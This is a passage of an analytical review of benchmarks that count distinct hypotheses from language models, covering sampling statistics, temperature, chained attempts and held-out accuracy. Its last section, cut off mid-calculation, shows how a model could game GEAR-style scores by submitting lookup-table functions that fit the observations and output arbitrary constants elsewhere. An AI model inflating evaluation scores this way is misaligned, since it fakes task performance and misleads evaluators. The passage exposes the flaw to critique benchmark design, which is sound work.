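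The classifier's reliability is also a concern. Zhang and colleagues tested it on the remaining 100 pairs and report its accuracy as 79% in the main text but 71% in an appendix. With only 100 pairs, either figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points.

Errors of this size matter more in a count than in a single comparison, because a new answer may be compared with as many as nine others, and one wrong match is enough to leave it uncounted. Suppose the classifier wrongly matches one in five pairs of different answers, and its errors are independent. Ten completely different answers would form only about 5.5 groups on average. If it also wrongly separates one in five pairs of equivalent answers, ten versions of the same answer would form about two groups. Average counts would therefore range from about 2 to 5.5 instead of from 1 to 10. Llama-3.2-1B's average of 6.74 suggests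 that the classifier does better than this on answers that are obviously different. Still, a count of 2.88 is only a rough estimate of the number of different ideas.

Another problem is that the count can depend on a random draw even if every judgement is reasonable. Imagine three explanations for a server failure: "the server ran out of memory", "the new release leaks memory" and "the new release has a bug". A judge might match the second with each of the others but see the first and third as different. If the memory leak comes first and running out of memory second, they form one group. The program then compares the bug with a randomly drawn member of that group. It counts one hypothesis if it draws the leak and two if it draws running out of memory.

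### Judging whole sets

HypoArena, a benchmark of open-ended hypotheses, does not count them. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark's 988 cases from research papers, financial filings, accident investigations and reports on computer failures. They removed the conclusions and asked models to propose hypotheses from the remaining facts. Each model gives one main hypothesis in the 625 scientific cases and any number in the other 363.

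A judge model then compares two models' answers to the same case. The criteria are how well each hypothesis is grounded in the facts, how much insight it adds and how good its supporting evidence is. For sets, the criteria also include whether the hypotheses cover a broad range of explanations, really differ and would help an investigator. The judge gives one overall verdict, from a clear win for one side to a clear win for the other. It compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a statistical model turns the verdicts into a ranking. Extra hypotheses are supposed to help only if they widen the coverage without repeating others or lowering the quality.

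This is a sensible way to choose between models, but it doesn't measure how many different hypotheses either model found, because a win might come from variety or from better evidence. The judge also scored each criterion separately from 1 to 5, but those scores were bunched near the top. In the financial cases, every entry averaged between 3.98 and 5 for distinctness.

Zhong and colleagues checked the judge against 1,500 comparisons made by experts in three fields. With the three fields combined, the experts' and judge's rankings of models had a Kendall correlation of 0.90, so they put about 95% of the pairs of models in the same order. The correlation was 0.97 in finance, 0.85 in social science and 0.53 in biomedicine, where they ordered only about three quarters of the pairs the same way.

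A second judge model produced a similar ranking, with models moving by about one place on average. But the two judges agreed on only 66% of individual comparisons, each of which could be a win for either side or a tie. Averaging over hundreds of cases removes much of this noise, but a scientist comparing two lists of hypotheses about one problem couldn't do that.

The expert comparisons also give little evidence about when two hypotheses count as the same. Of the three fields, only finance allowed more than one hypothesis per answer, and the finance experts gave an overall preference between lists. So they could agree with the judge about which list was better but disagree about how many different hypotheses it contained.

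## How does the way a model is sampled change its count?

Two testers who use the same distinctness rule can still get very different counts from the same model. One may ask for each hypothesis in a fresh conversation (independent sampling), while the other shows the model its earlier hypotheses each time (chained sampling). They may also allow different numbers of attempts (budgets) or set different levels of randomness in the model's word choice. Independent sampling is the easiest to analyse because a short formula predicts the count.

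### What independent attempts can find

Suppose there are *M* admissible hypotheses, and on each attempt the model produces hypothesis *h* with probability *p*(*h*). It misses *h* on one attempt with probability 1 − *p*(*h*), and on all *N* attempts with probability (1 − *p*(*h*))^*N*. The chance that it finds *h* at least once is 1 minus that. Averaging over the admissible set gives

expected recovery = (1/*M*) Σ (1 − (1 − *p*(*h*))^*N*),

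a formula that Chen and colleagues include in the 2026 version of HypoSpace. If the model sometimes proposes invalid hypotheses, the probabilities add up to less than 1.

A model that generates only valid hypotheses has the highest expected recovery when it generates each one with equal probability, *p*(*h*) = 1/*M*. Even then it repeats some hypotheses, because each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. With as many attempts as there are hypotheses, it finds on average 68% of a list of four, 64% of a list of 27 and 63% of a list of 160. As the list grows, the figure approaches 1 − 1/*e*, or 63.2%. With three times as many attempts, it would find about 95%.

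### HypoSpace's scores against this baseline

HypoSpace usually allows as many attempts as there are hypotheses on the list, so a model sampled independently couldn't average much more than 63% of a long list. Yet GPT-5 and Grok-4 found nearly all of the 27 block structures. A sampler that drew each structure independently and with equal probability would find all 27 in 27 attempts only about once in 40 billion runs. These models must have had access to their earlier proposals.

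The descriptions of the method are less clear about whether the models had a history. Chen and colleagues include one in their formulas, and in the 2026 version they call the standard procedure memory-based decoding. But they also refer to independent samples, and the 2025 version lists "explicit memory across samples" among the methods that researchers could still develop. The instructions for running their code don't mention a history. The near-perfect scores are the best evidence that the models had one.

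With chained sampling, a model that ignored the history and picked evenly would recover roughly 63% of the hypotheses, so that figure is a useful baseline for the longer lists rather than a ceiling. On the list of 160 diagrams, an even sampler's recovery would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about three standard deviations above the baseline, so the history probably helped them. Grok-4 was about two below it, which suggests that it kept repeating certain diagrams. But Grok-4 did best of the three on the 125 block structures, so this wasn't a general weakness.

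The baseline is lower for models that make some invalid proposals. If a share *v* of a model's proposals are valid and the model spreads them evenly, its expected recovery on a long list is about 1 − *e*^(−*v*). The table applies this formula to the hard version of the genetics task.

| Model | Validity | Recovery if valid picks were even and independent | Actual recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65% | 48% | 48% |
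| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 41% | 47% |
| Grok-4 | 41% | 33% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 34% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37% | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 49% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 49% | 11% |

GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B did far worse than random choice, although they apparently had access to their earlier answers. GPT-5 matched random choice exactly, but its answers were unevenly spread, covering 68% of the simple rules and none of the complex ones. Random picks from the simple rules alone would have found about 60% of them, so GPT-5 avoided repeats slightly better than chance but lost that advantage because it found no complex rules.

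### A model with favourites

Most models don't choose evenly. Suppose a model takes a share α of its proposals from *K* favourite hypotheses. However many attempts it spends on the favourites, it can find at most *K* of them. It makes *N*(1 − α) other proposals on average, and each can add at most one hypothesis. The expected number found is therefore at most

*K* + *N*(1 − α),

which is another result in the 2026 version of HypoSpace. With 160 admissible hypotheses, 160 attempts, 40 favourites and α = 0.9, the limit is 40 + 16 = 56 hypotheses, or 35% of the list.

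In this example, the limit is close to the count one would see. If the model samples evenly among the hypotheses it generates most often and evenly among the rest, the recovery formula gives about 54 distinct hypotheses. Tripling the budget to 480 attempts raises that to about 80, or half the list, whereas an even sampler would find 95% of the list. Each of the other 120 hypotheses has a one in 1,200 chance of appearing on a given attempt, so finding most of them would take thousands of attempts.

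Real models' samples can be even more concentrated. In an experiment in *The Road Less Traveled* (2025), a model generated 500 paths one at a time and produced only 11 different ones. The number of different paths stopped growing early, so generating more would have added few new ones.

Growth in the count slows even when a model samples independently and every hypothesis is equally likely, so the slowdown that Chen and colleagues cite as a sign of mode collapse doesn't by itself show that a model favours some hypotheses over others. On a list of 160, an even sampler finds about 63 hypotheses in its first 80 attempts and only about 38 more in its next 80. The curve has to flatten sooner than this to be evidence of favouring. With chained sampling, a model could in principle find a new hypothesis on every attempt, so a slowdown there does show that it is making mistakes or repeating itself.

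### Stopping after three bad attempts

GEAR has no fixed budget and stops sampling at the third bad hypothesis. A hypothesis is bad if it doesn't run, doesn't fit the observations or mostly repeats earlier predictions. Suppose each attempt is good with probability *p*, independently of the others. The expected number of good attempts before the first bad one is *p*/(1 − *p*), and the same number is expected between the first and second bad ones and between the second and third. The expected count is therefore 3*p*/(1 − *p*).

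| Chance that an attempt is good | Expected count under GEAR's rule | Expected count in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75 | 2 |
| 50% | 3 | 5 |
| 80% | 12 | 8 |
| 90% | 27 | 9 |
| 95% | 57 | 9.5 |

Under GEAR's rule, a model that succeeds 90% of the time produces, on average, more than twice as many hypotheses as one that succeeds 80% of the time. GEAR treats this number as a proxy for a model's overall capacity to generate hypotheses, but much of a large gap between two models' counts can come from a small gap in reliability. The count is also very noisy for strong models. At *p* = 0.9, its standard deviation is about 16, so two runs of the same model could easily give 12 and 40.

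The chance of success falls during a run because each accepted hypothesis leaves fewer new ones to find. At its 95% consistency rate on List Functions, o1 would have averaged around 57 consistent hypotheses per problem if it had never repeated itself. But across the benchmarks, it produced only about two to four more consistent hypotheses per problem than the weaker models. Repetition must have ended its List Functions runs long before errors would have, as it did on ACRE. GEAR's count therefore depends mainly on how often hypotheses fit the evidence when the model is weak, and on the 80% cutoff for repeated predictions when it is strong.

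The rule also lowers the consistency rate, which He and colleagues calculate for each problem and then average. A run that begins with three misfits ends with a score of zero, while a luckier run continues but still counts as one problem. A model that fits the observations on half its attempts and never repeats itself would have an average consistency rate of only 42% under this rule. A fixed number of attempts would avoid this bias and make the counts easier to compare.

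### Counting useful results in practical tasks

VTC-Bench, from *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (Le Bronnec and Yokota, 2026), uses fixed budgets. In each of its five tasks, a program can check each result and decide whether it is new.

| Task | Problems | One attempt | What counts as one result | Main budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule design | 164 | A molecule with the requested properties | A core structure of rings and the links between them | 20 |
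| Repository repair | 230 | A fix for a known security flaw | The set of functions that a working fix changes | 10 |
| Bug finding | 188 | Up to five test inputs for a program | A group of faulty programs that fail the same tests | 5 |
| Diagnosis | 302 | Up to seven diagnoses for a patient | A diagnosis on the reference list | 5 |
| Evidence search | 739 | Up to five passages that help answer a question | A part of the answer that a passage supports | 10 |

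In the first two tasks, the score is the number of different results. In the other three, it is the share of a fixed list that the model covers, as in HypoSpace. Le Bronnec and Yokota call both scores validated task coverage.

Only the diagnosis task asks for explanations of observations. Its reference list comes from the diagnoses doctors published for each case, so a plausible diagnosis they left out gets no credit. The benchmark is better evidence about how sampling affects counts in general than about how models reason from observations.

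To estimate coverage for a budget of *k*, Le Bronnec and Yokota collect a larger number of independent attempts, *K*, and average over every possible choice of *k* of them. They don't have to go through the choices one by one. If *n* of the *K* attempts contain a particular result, the share of choices that include it is

1 − C(*K* − *n*, *k*) / C(*K*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Adding these shares over all results gives the expected count. For tasks with a fixed list, each result has a weight, so the total is a share of the list.

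For example, suppose that ten of 20 attempts at a repair change one set of functions, two change another, and eight fail. Of the possible choices of five attempts, 98% include the first result and 45% include the second, so the expected count is 1.43. Programmers more often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts works. For five attempts here, it is 99.6%. Pass@k is the same calculation with every working answer counted as the same result, so it can't distinguish this model from one whose 12 working attempts all change the same functions.

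### The best single answers and the best sets

Le Bronnec and Yokota tested four open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-4.7 and two versions of Qwen3.6. They ran each at three temperatures, with and without thinking before the answer, for a total of 24 configurations. For each task, they picked the five configurations with the best single attempts and compared their coverage with the highest that any configuration achieved. The five fell short by 12.1% on average. The shortfall was 2.2% in evidence search and 25% in repository repair, where none of the five was among the top five for coverage.

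The repair results show how this happens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash fixed the flaw 59% of the time in its best configuration for single attempts, while GLM-4.7 fixed it 49% of the time in the configuration with the highest coverage.

| Average per problem in ten attempts | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Working fixes | 5.9 | 4.9 |
| Working fixes with different text | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Different sets of changed functions | 1.5 | 2.0 |

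Nearly all of DeepSeek's working fixes differed in their text, but they mostly changed the same functions. Comparing the text would rank DeepSeek above GLM, while VTC-Bench, which compares the functions changed, ranks GLM higher. It's debatable which ranking is right, because VTC-Bench counts two different repair strategies within one function as one result, and counts a fix as new if it makes an unnecessary change to a second function. Le Bronnec and Yokota acknowledge that their rule records where a fix changes the code, not how it works. Without the repair task, the average shortfall is about 9%.

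Another part of the 12.1% comes from how quality is scored and has little to do with repeated attempts. For diagnosis and evidence search, the quality score is precision, the share of submitted items that are correct. A model can raise its precision by submitting only its safest diagnoses, but it will then cover less of the list even on its first attempt. When Le Bronnec and Yokota ranked configurations by their coverage on one attempt, the shortfall across all five tasks was 9.0%, which is probably the better estimate of what a tester loses by ignoring the budget.

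Thinking before answering also helped single attempts more often than it helped sets of attempts. It improved quality in 44 of 60 comparisons and coverage in 36. In 23 comparisons, one improved while the other got worse.

### Temperature

Lowering the temperature makes a model pick its most likely next word more often. Suppose two opening words lead to two different hypotheses, and at temperature 1 the model picks them 90% and 10% of the time. At temperature 0.6 the split becomes about 97.5% to 2.5%, and at 1.2 it becomes about 86% to 14%. The chance of generating the rarer hypothesis at least once in five independent attempts is therefore about 12% at 0.6 and 52% at 1.2.

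In VTC-Bench, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 increased coverage in 38 of 40 comparisons. In 25 of those 38, the quality of single attempts fell. The median gain in coverage across all 40 was about 6%, though one configuration in molecule design gained 44%.

The two exceptions were both in molecule design. One was a drop of 0.4%, which could easily be noise. The other, GLM-4.7 without thinking, shows when raising the temperature stops helping. At 0.6, the model produced about 6.5 molecules with the right properties in 20 attempts, and about 6.0 of them were distinct. At 1.2, it produced only 5.4 valid molecules, though almost all were distinct. Few of its valid molecules had been repeats at 0.6, so the extra variety at 1.2 couldn't make up for the extra mistakes.

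In HypoSpace, Chen and colleagues also changed the temperature, tripled the budget, and varied top-p, a setting that limits each choice to the most likely words whose probabilities add up to *p*. They didn't find the consistent benefit from temperature that Le Bronnec and Yokota did.

One likely reason is that a model in HypoSpace can avoid repeats by checking its earlier proposals. All 40 comparisons in VTC-Bench used independent sampling, where only randomness makes one attempt differ from another. If a model in HypoSpace repeats itself because it has lost track of 100 diagrams, a higher temperature won't help.

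The tasks also differ in how easily a mistake makes an answer invalid. Every molecule prompt in VTC-Bench has at least 5,000 known solutions, so a random change to a valid molecule may well give another valid one. In HypoSpace, a single wrong arrow can make a causal diagram contradict the observations. Le Bronnec and Yokota ran their chained experiments only at temperature 1, so we can't tell from their results which of these reasons matters more.

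### Showing a model its earlier answers

In those chained experiments, a model saw its earlier submissions, but not whether they had worked, and had to produce something different. Le Bronnec and Yokota ran three chains per problem and compared them with the same number of independent attempts. The budget was 20 attempts for molecule design and five for the other tasks. They tested eight configurations, running each model with and without thinking.

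| Task | Average change in coverage from chaining | Configurations that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule design | +16.0% | 6 of 8 |
| Evidence search | +8.3% | 8 of 8 |
| Bug finding | +0.7% | 4 of 8 |
| Diagnosis | −7.9% | 1 of 8 |
| Repository repair | −11.5% | 0 of 8 |

The average for molecule design combines very different results with and without thinking. With thinking, all four models improved, by 23% to 46%. Without it, the changes ranged from a 22% loss to a 14% gain. A history is probably more useful to a model that can compare a new molecule with the old ones before answering. This fits the HypoSpace results, where the models that reason at length made much better use of their attempts.

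In evidence search, a model that can see its earlier queries and passages can look for the missing part of the answer. In repair, chaining hardly changed the share of fixes that worked or the number with different text, but the fixes changed fewer distinct sets of functions. When asked for a different fix, the models apparently rewrote the code in the same places.

For diagnosis, the share of submitted diagnoses that were on the reference list fell from about 22% to 12%. The first answer already contains up to seven diagnoses, and the reference list has about eight on average. A model that has to give a substantially different list may have to replace its best ideas with less likely ones. Some of these could still be reasonable diagnoses that the doctors didn't list, so the drop may exaggerate the harm.

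Other experiments also give mixed results. *The Road Less Traveled* found that asking for five or ten different paths in a single answer uncovered paths that 500 separate requests had missed. But *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models becoming "lazy" when they see earlier solutions. They wrote much less reasoning and sometimes copied a previous solution word for word. On one programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program on its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts, even though it had been told its earlier programs gave a wrong answer.

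The count also depends on what the tester asks the model to do with the history. GEAR prompts the model for something different from its earlier hypotheses, while many systems for automated discovery have it build on earlier candidates to find better ones. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) compared several such systems with parallel attempts that began from the same starting solutions. Some form of sequential search generally reached a higher score, but the sequential systems consistently produced less varied candidates, and their variety declined as the search went on. A tester who counted hypotheses from one of these systems might therefore greatly underestimate how many the model could find if asked for different ones.

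## Does generating more hypotheses improve held-out answers?

If a model's first rule is wrong, a later one might be right. Generating more rules improves a held-out score only if one of them answers the held-out cases correctly and there is a way to select it without seeing those cases. Checking the rules against the observations eliminates any that contradict them, but it can't distinguish between rules that all fit.

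Suppose a model's attempts are independent and each has a 10% chance of fitting the observations. Eight attempts produce at least one fitting rule 57% of the time. If 90% of fitting rules also pass the held-out test, and the model submits one of its fitting rules at random, its accuracy rises from 9% with one attempt to 51% with eight. If only 20% of fitting rules pass, accuracy rises from 2% to 11%, and more attempts cannot raise it above 20%. To exceed that limit, the model would need another observation, a second submission or a good reason to prefer one rule.

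Extra attempts also help less when the first one usually fits. On List Functions, about 95% of o1's hypotheses fitted the observations, so eliminating misfits could add only about five points.

### Testing hypotheses on the examples

In *Hypothesis Search*, Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 64 hypotheses in English for each of 100 ARC puzzles, condense them into eight, and write eight programs for each of those. They then ran the programs on each puzzle's examples. If no program fitted, they gave GPT-4 the errors and had it revise its programs, up to three times.

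| Method | Puzzles solved out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 17 |
| 64 programs, no hypotheses in English | 23 |
| Eight condensed hypotheses, no revision | 24 |
| Eight condensed hypotheses, three revisions | 30 |
| Correct hypothesis picked by a person from the 64, three revisions | 33 |
| Hypothesis written by a person, three revisions | 45 |

With 64 programs and no revision, writing hypotheses first gained only one puzzle (24 against 23). The other six came from revising programs that had failed on the examples, and the description of the program-only method mentions no revisions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that checking programs against the examples helps than that generating many hypotheses does.

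It also shows where the process failed. Human annotators found a correct hypothesis among the 64 for only 49 puzzles, so better selection could not have helped with the other 51. GPT-4 turned 33 of the 49 correct hypotheses into working programs. Programs that fitted all the examples almost always passed the test as well, so choosing between them was hardly a problem. GEAR's first simulation had a very different result, but GEAR often showed models fewer examples and kept asking for alternatives after they had found a rule that fitted. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) similarly reports that models were very good at proposing rules and did well on the tasks once a separate program filtered the proposals.

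In *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) tested variety more directly. They asked a model to list eight concepts that might be relevant, such as "arithmetic operations", and to write one hypothesis for each. They compared this with eight independent attempts, in tasks involving lists of numbers, small grids, short programs and text editing. With both methods, the model submitted a hypothesis that fitted all the examples, if it had one.

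| Model | Different programs among eight | Change in accuracy, eight hypotheses | Change in accuracy, one hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.2 → 4.6 | +4.5 points | +4.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 → 4.7 | +3.3 | −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.6 → 5.6 | +5.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.8 → 4.5 | +4.1 | +0.9 |

The last column is a control. If the concepts simply helped the model reason, they should also help when it writes only one hypothesis. The concepts did little or nothing for three of the models in this case, which suggests that variety caused most of the gain. GPT-4o-mini gained almost as much with one hypothesis as with eight, so its improvement may have little to do with variety.

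Across tasks, though, the number of different programs a model writes is a poor predictor of how many problems it solves. On the grid puzzles, the models wrote about six or seven different programs in eight attempts and solved at most 12% of the problems. On text editing, they wrote two to four and solved 64% to 83%. The count includes programs that don't fit the examples, and a model that knows the right rule tends to repeat it.

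### GEAR's second simulation

He and colleagues asked whether hypotheses that add more diversity are more likely to pass hidden cases. For each problem, they drew one to four hidden cases and a comparison set of zero, one or two hypotheses that fitted the observations. They then took pairs of other fitting hypotheses and gave each member a score:

Score(*f*) = (*g*(*f*) + Δγ(*f*) + Δβ(*f*)) / 3.

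Here *g* is the share of probe inputs on which *f* returns an output, and Δγ and Δβ are the increases in γ- and β-diversity from adding *f* to the comparison set. For example, suppose the set contains one hypothesis and *f* disagrees with it on 30% of the probe inputs. If both always return an output, *g* is 1, Δγ is 0.3 and Δβ is 0.46, so the score is 0.59. If *f* disagreed on 60%, the score would be 0.78.

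He and colleagues divided the pass rate of the higher-scoring hypotheses by that of the lower-scoring ones. The result is a ratio of probabilities, though they call it an odds ratio. The ratio was above 1 in most settings and moved towards 1 as the number of hidden cases rose. They conclude that more diverse predictions are more likely to cover the unseen evidence.

When the comparison set is empty, the score doesn't measure diversity. Δβ is zero because there is no pair to compare, and Δγ equals *g*, so the higher-scoring hypothesis is the one that returns an output on more probes. A program that often crashes on probes will probably also crash on some hidden cases.

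Comparison sets of one or two hypotheses have a different problem, because He et al. discarded every set that already contained a hypothesis passing the hidden cases. This favours hypotheses that differ from those in the set, even if they are no more likely to be right.

To see why, suppose the comparison set contains one hypothesis, C. Hypothesis A disagrees with C on 60% of inputs and hypothesis B disagrees with C on 30%, but A and B are equally likely to pass the hidden cases. When A or B passes, C also passes if it agrees with that hypothesis on every hidden case, and the rule then discards the comparison. With one hidden case, the rule therefore keeps 60% of A's passes but only 30% of B's. The table assumes that disagreements are independent across hidden cases.

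| Hidden cases | A's passes that remain | B's passes that remain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 84% | 51% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 94% | 66% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 97% | 76% | 1.3 |

The ratio starts above 1 and falls towards 1, the same pattern that He and colleagues found. If nothing were discarded, the ratio would be exactly 1 in every row. The discarding rule could therefore produce the reported pattern by itself, although their chart may also reflect a real tendency for unusual hypotheses to be right.

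The discarding makes sense if the aim is to have at least one passing hypothesis in the set, because a new hypothesis can help only when the existing ones fail. The simulation then supports the modest advice to try something quite different if the current hypotheses are all wrong. But to answer a held-out question, a model has to choose a hypothesis without being told whether its current ones are wrong.

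### Training on GEAR's signals

If diversity helps, training a model to produce it should raise its held-out accuracy. He and colleagues tried this with three small models, using pairs of the hypotheses they had already collected. One hypothesis in each pair counted as better because it ran and the other didn't, because it fitted the observations and the other didn't, or because both fitted and it had the higher GEAR score. The training made the better hypothesis more likely relative to the worse one and used no gold answers.

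They mixed the three kinds of pair in two ways. One mixture used equal numbers of each. The other, which they call a momentum curriculum, shifted weight towards whichever kind the model was learning fastest. They also trained each model on each kind alone. For testing, they held out 40 problems from each of the four benchmarks, restored the original split between examples and test cases, and asked for three hypotheses per problem. The table shows top-3 accuracy, which gives credit if any of the three is right.

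| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | NextCoder-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 6.8% | 5.5% |
| Format only | 4.1% | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| Consistency only | 2.8% | 8.6% | 8.0% |
| GEAR score only | 2.0% | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| All three, equal numbers | 4.9% | 7.7% | 7.4% |
| All three, momentum curriculum | 6.5% | 9.5% | 9.2% |

All three models did best with the momentum curriculum, but the rest of the table gives little reason to credit diversity. Before training, Llama produced a usable program only 15% of the time. Training on format alone raised that to 94% and accounts for 3.7 points of Llama's 6.1-point improvement. He et al. write that format training alone doesn't meaningfully raise top-3 accuracy. That is true of the other two models, but Llama's accuracy rose tenfold.

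For Qwen and NextCoder, consistency training alone produced about two thirds of the full gain. Training on the GEAR score alone left both models slightly below where they started. These drops are probably noise, since one percentage point is less than two of the 160 held-out problems, but neither model showed any sign of a benefit.

The diversity signal may still help once a model can write rules that fit. He and colleagues argue along similar lines that a hypothesis has to run before anyone can check its consistency, and has to be consistent before its diversity counts. Training a model on format and consistency together, without the GEAR score, would test this by showing how much of the gain remained. The published runs don't include that combination.

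If the training worked by making the second and third hypotheses more varied, top-3 accuracy should have risen more than top-1 accuracy. Under the momentum curriculum, Qwen's top-1 accuracy rose by 3.1 points, from 3.5% to 6.6%, while its top-3 accuracy rose by 2.7. NextCoder's top-1 accuracy rose by 4.0 points and its top-3 accuracy by 3.7. For these two models, the first hypothesis accounted for the whole improvement. Only Llama's gain was noticeably larger when its later hypotheses were counted.

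Accuracy didn't rise with measured diversity either. NextCoder's β rose from 0.14 to 0.22 after format training alone, and to 0.20 after training on the GEAR score alone, which lowered its accuracy. Consistency training cut its β to 0.05 and raised its accuracy by 2.5 points. These β values are unreliable because fewer than 4% of NextCoder's hypotheses fitted the observations in any run, but they give no evidence that more diversity meant better answers.

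### When asking for variety makes each hypothesis worse

A model asked to propose something different may give up its best idea. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval*, measured this loss in a task of working out what a number in a company's accounts refers to. A model proposes an interpretation of the number, and a search engine uses it to retrieve 200 of 17,388 possible accounting concepts.

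In a pilot experiment, they generated four interpretations per number and measured coverage, the share of numbers for which at least one of the four searches found the right concept. They also merged each set of four searches into a single list of 200.

| Method | One search, on average | Any of four searches | Merged list of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent samples | 63.3% | 73.5% | 66.1% |
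| Four samples with a prompt for diversity | 55.5% | 66.4% | 55.5% |

The diversity prompt reduced the average overlap between two searches (shared concepts divided by all concepts found) from 0.64 to 0.50, but the extra variety helped very little. Going from one search to four added 10.9 points with the diversity prompt, compared with 10.2 points with ordinary samples, and the prompt made each individual search 7.8 points worse. After merging, the varied set did worse than a single ordinary interpretation, which found the right concept 62.9% of the time.

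Ma and colleagues used tables from only 30 sources in this pilot and don't claim the result holds generally. Lee and colleagues got a better result by suggesting a different concept for each hypothesis. But a similar method in the pilot, which directed each interpretation towards a different aspect of the number, also had lower coverage than ordinary sampling (68.2%).

Ma and colleagues also show that selecting among hypotheses can be hard. They had a language model rate how well candidate concepts matched each interpretation. When the right concept was among the candidates, the model rated it above the others in 85% of cases. But its ratings barely distinguished right interpretations from wrong ones, scoring 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers therefore used the ratings to reorder the concepts rather than to choose an interpretation.

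Combining more hypotheses does not always improve accuracy either. *Diverge to Induce Prompting* (2026) has a model write several draft plans and turn them into one before answering. Five to seven drafts generally worked best, but Llama 4 Scout's accuracy fell from 84.5% with five to 82.4% with seven.

### Searching for better candidates

When a program can score every candidate, the scores can guide which candidates a model generates next. Varied candidates may then help by keeping the search from settling too early on one kind of answer.

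Some of the evidence comes from comparing models. In *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026), AI agents develop signals for predicting investment returns over several rounds. Across 28 runs, agents whose ideas within a round were less similar tended to get higher scores, with a rank correlation of −0.43 between similarity and score. But the runs used only four models, and the two GPT models had the most varied ideas and the most accepted signals. The benchmark also rejects signals that are too closely correlated with accepted ones, so the scoring rewards variety.

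Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*, compared search methods that used the same models and the same number of evaluations. Their method, EvoDiverse, keeps two populations of candidates. In both, a language model writes new candidates based on existing ones, and better candidates are more likely to survive. Selection is strict in the "cold" population and lenient in the "hot" one, so unusual candidates survive longer there.

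The two populations sometimes swap candidates. If the hot candidate is better than the cold one, they always swap. If it is worse, the probability of a swap falls exponentially with the difference in quality. Good candidates can therefore move into the cold population for refinement without many weak ones entering it.

In one test, the programs had to fit 26 circles into a square without overlaps and maximize the sum of their radii. Each method could evaluate 1,000 programs.

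| Method | Best sum of radii | Diversity of programs |
|---|---|---|
| One population | 2.499 | 0.61 |
| Two populations with frequent migration | 2.425 | 0.48 |
| Two separate populations | 2.411 | 0.76 |
| EvoDiverse | 2.546 | 0.78 |

EvoDiverse had the best result and the highest diversity. But the two separate populations were nearly as diverse and had the worst result, while a single population came second with much less diversity. Diversity helped only when the search could move promising candidates to where it would refine them. The results on finding physics equations also suggest that diversity wasn't the whole explanation. EvoDiverse's best equations reached 41% accuracy, compared with 30% for the next-best method, but its diversity was only slightly higher (0.305 against 0.294).

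### Choosing the next experiment

More hypotheses can also improve the final answer by showing which observation to collect next. This is Platt's procedure, and it avoids having to choose between hypotheses that all fit the existing data. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) automated it for simulated experiments.

In their system, a small language model proposes many hypotheses, and a larger one turns them into a main hypothesis, some alternatives and a range of experiments worth considering. While confidence in the main hypothesis is low, the system picks the experiment on which the hypotheses' predictions differ most, refits the hypotheses to all the data, and repeats. To measure confidence, it refits the main hypothesis to random resamples of the data and checks whether the results agree. Once confidence is high, it chooses experiments that help estimate the numbers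 in the equation more precisely.

The tests covered altered laws of physics, enzyme reactions, and networks of genes that switch each other on or off. The table compares the system with the strongest other method on each task.

| Task | Measure | LLM-AutoSciLab | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | Right form of equation | 67.6% | 24.5% |
| Enzymes | Right form of equation | 35.1% | 31.6% |
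| Gene networks | Whole network right | 31.1% | 6.7% |

The physics results show why choosing experiments matters. PySR, a program that searches for equations but doesn't choose its own data, found an equation with almost exactly the right predictions on 75% of problems, but the right form of equation on only 24%. The figures for LLM-AutoSciLab were 82% and 68%. LLM-AutoSciLab's advantage was therefore much larger in identifying the law than in predicting new values, and testing only held-out predictions would have missed most of it.

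These comparisons don't isolate the effect of having several hypotheses, because LLM-AutoSciLab also uses a language model's knowledge of science and uses PySR itself to fit equations. Kabra and colleagues therefore removed one part of the system at a time. Performance dropped substantially on all three tasks when the hypotheses no longer guided the choice of experiments. Generating varied hypotheses mattered most in physics, where the model otherwise tended to fall back on textbook laws, even though the benchmark uses altered versions of them.

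Kabra and colleagues also claim that the system needs far fewer experiments than its competitors, but their figures for gene networks conflict. In the main text, they say that the second-best method couldn't match the system even with five times as many experiments. In an appendix, they say that GIES, the strongest competitor on that task, needed only 1.3 times as many. The main experiments had no measurement noise. When the researchers added noise to the gene data, the share of networks that the system got completely right fell sharply even at moderate noise levels, although its accuracy on individual links between genes declined slowly.

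## Can a model raise its count without explaining anything?

A model can raise its count by submitting lookup tables if the tester checks only that each hypothesis fits the observations and differs from the others. It can create a new hypothesis by changing a made-up output for an input it hasn't seen.

### Five functions that explain nothing

Suppose a model has seen four observations, and the tester uses GEAR's scores with 1,000 probe inputs, including the four observed inputs. The model submits five functions. Each returns the correct output on the four observed inputs and a constant *c* on all the others, with a different *c* for each function.

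All five functions fit the observations, so the validity is 100%. They also return an output on every probe, so their coverage is 100%. They make one shared prediction on each observed input and five different predictions on each of the other 996, so

γ = (4 × 1 + 996 × 5) / 1,000 = 4.984.

The maximum for five hypotheses is 5. Any two of the functions share four predictions out of a combined 1,996, so

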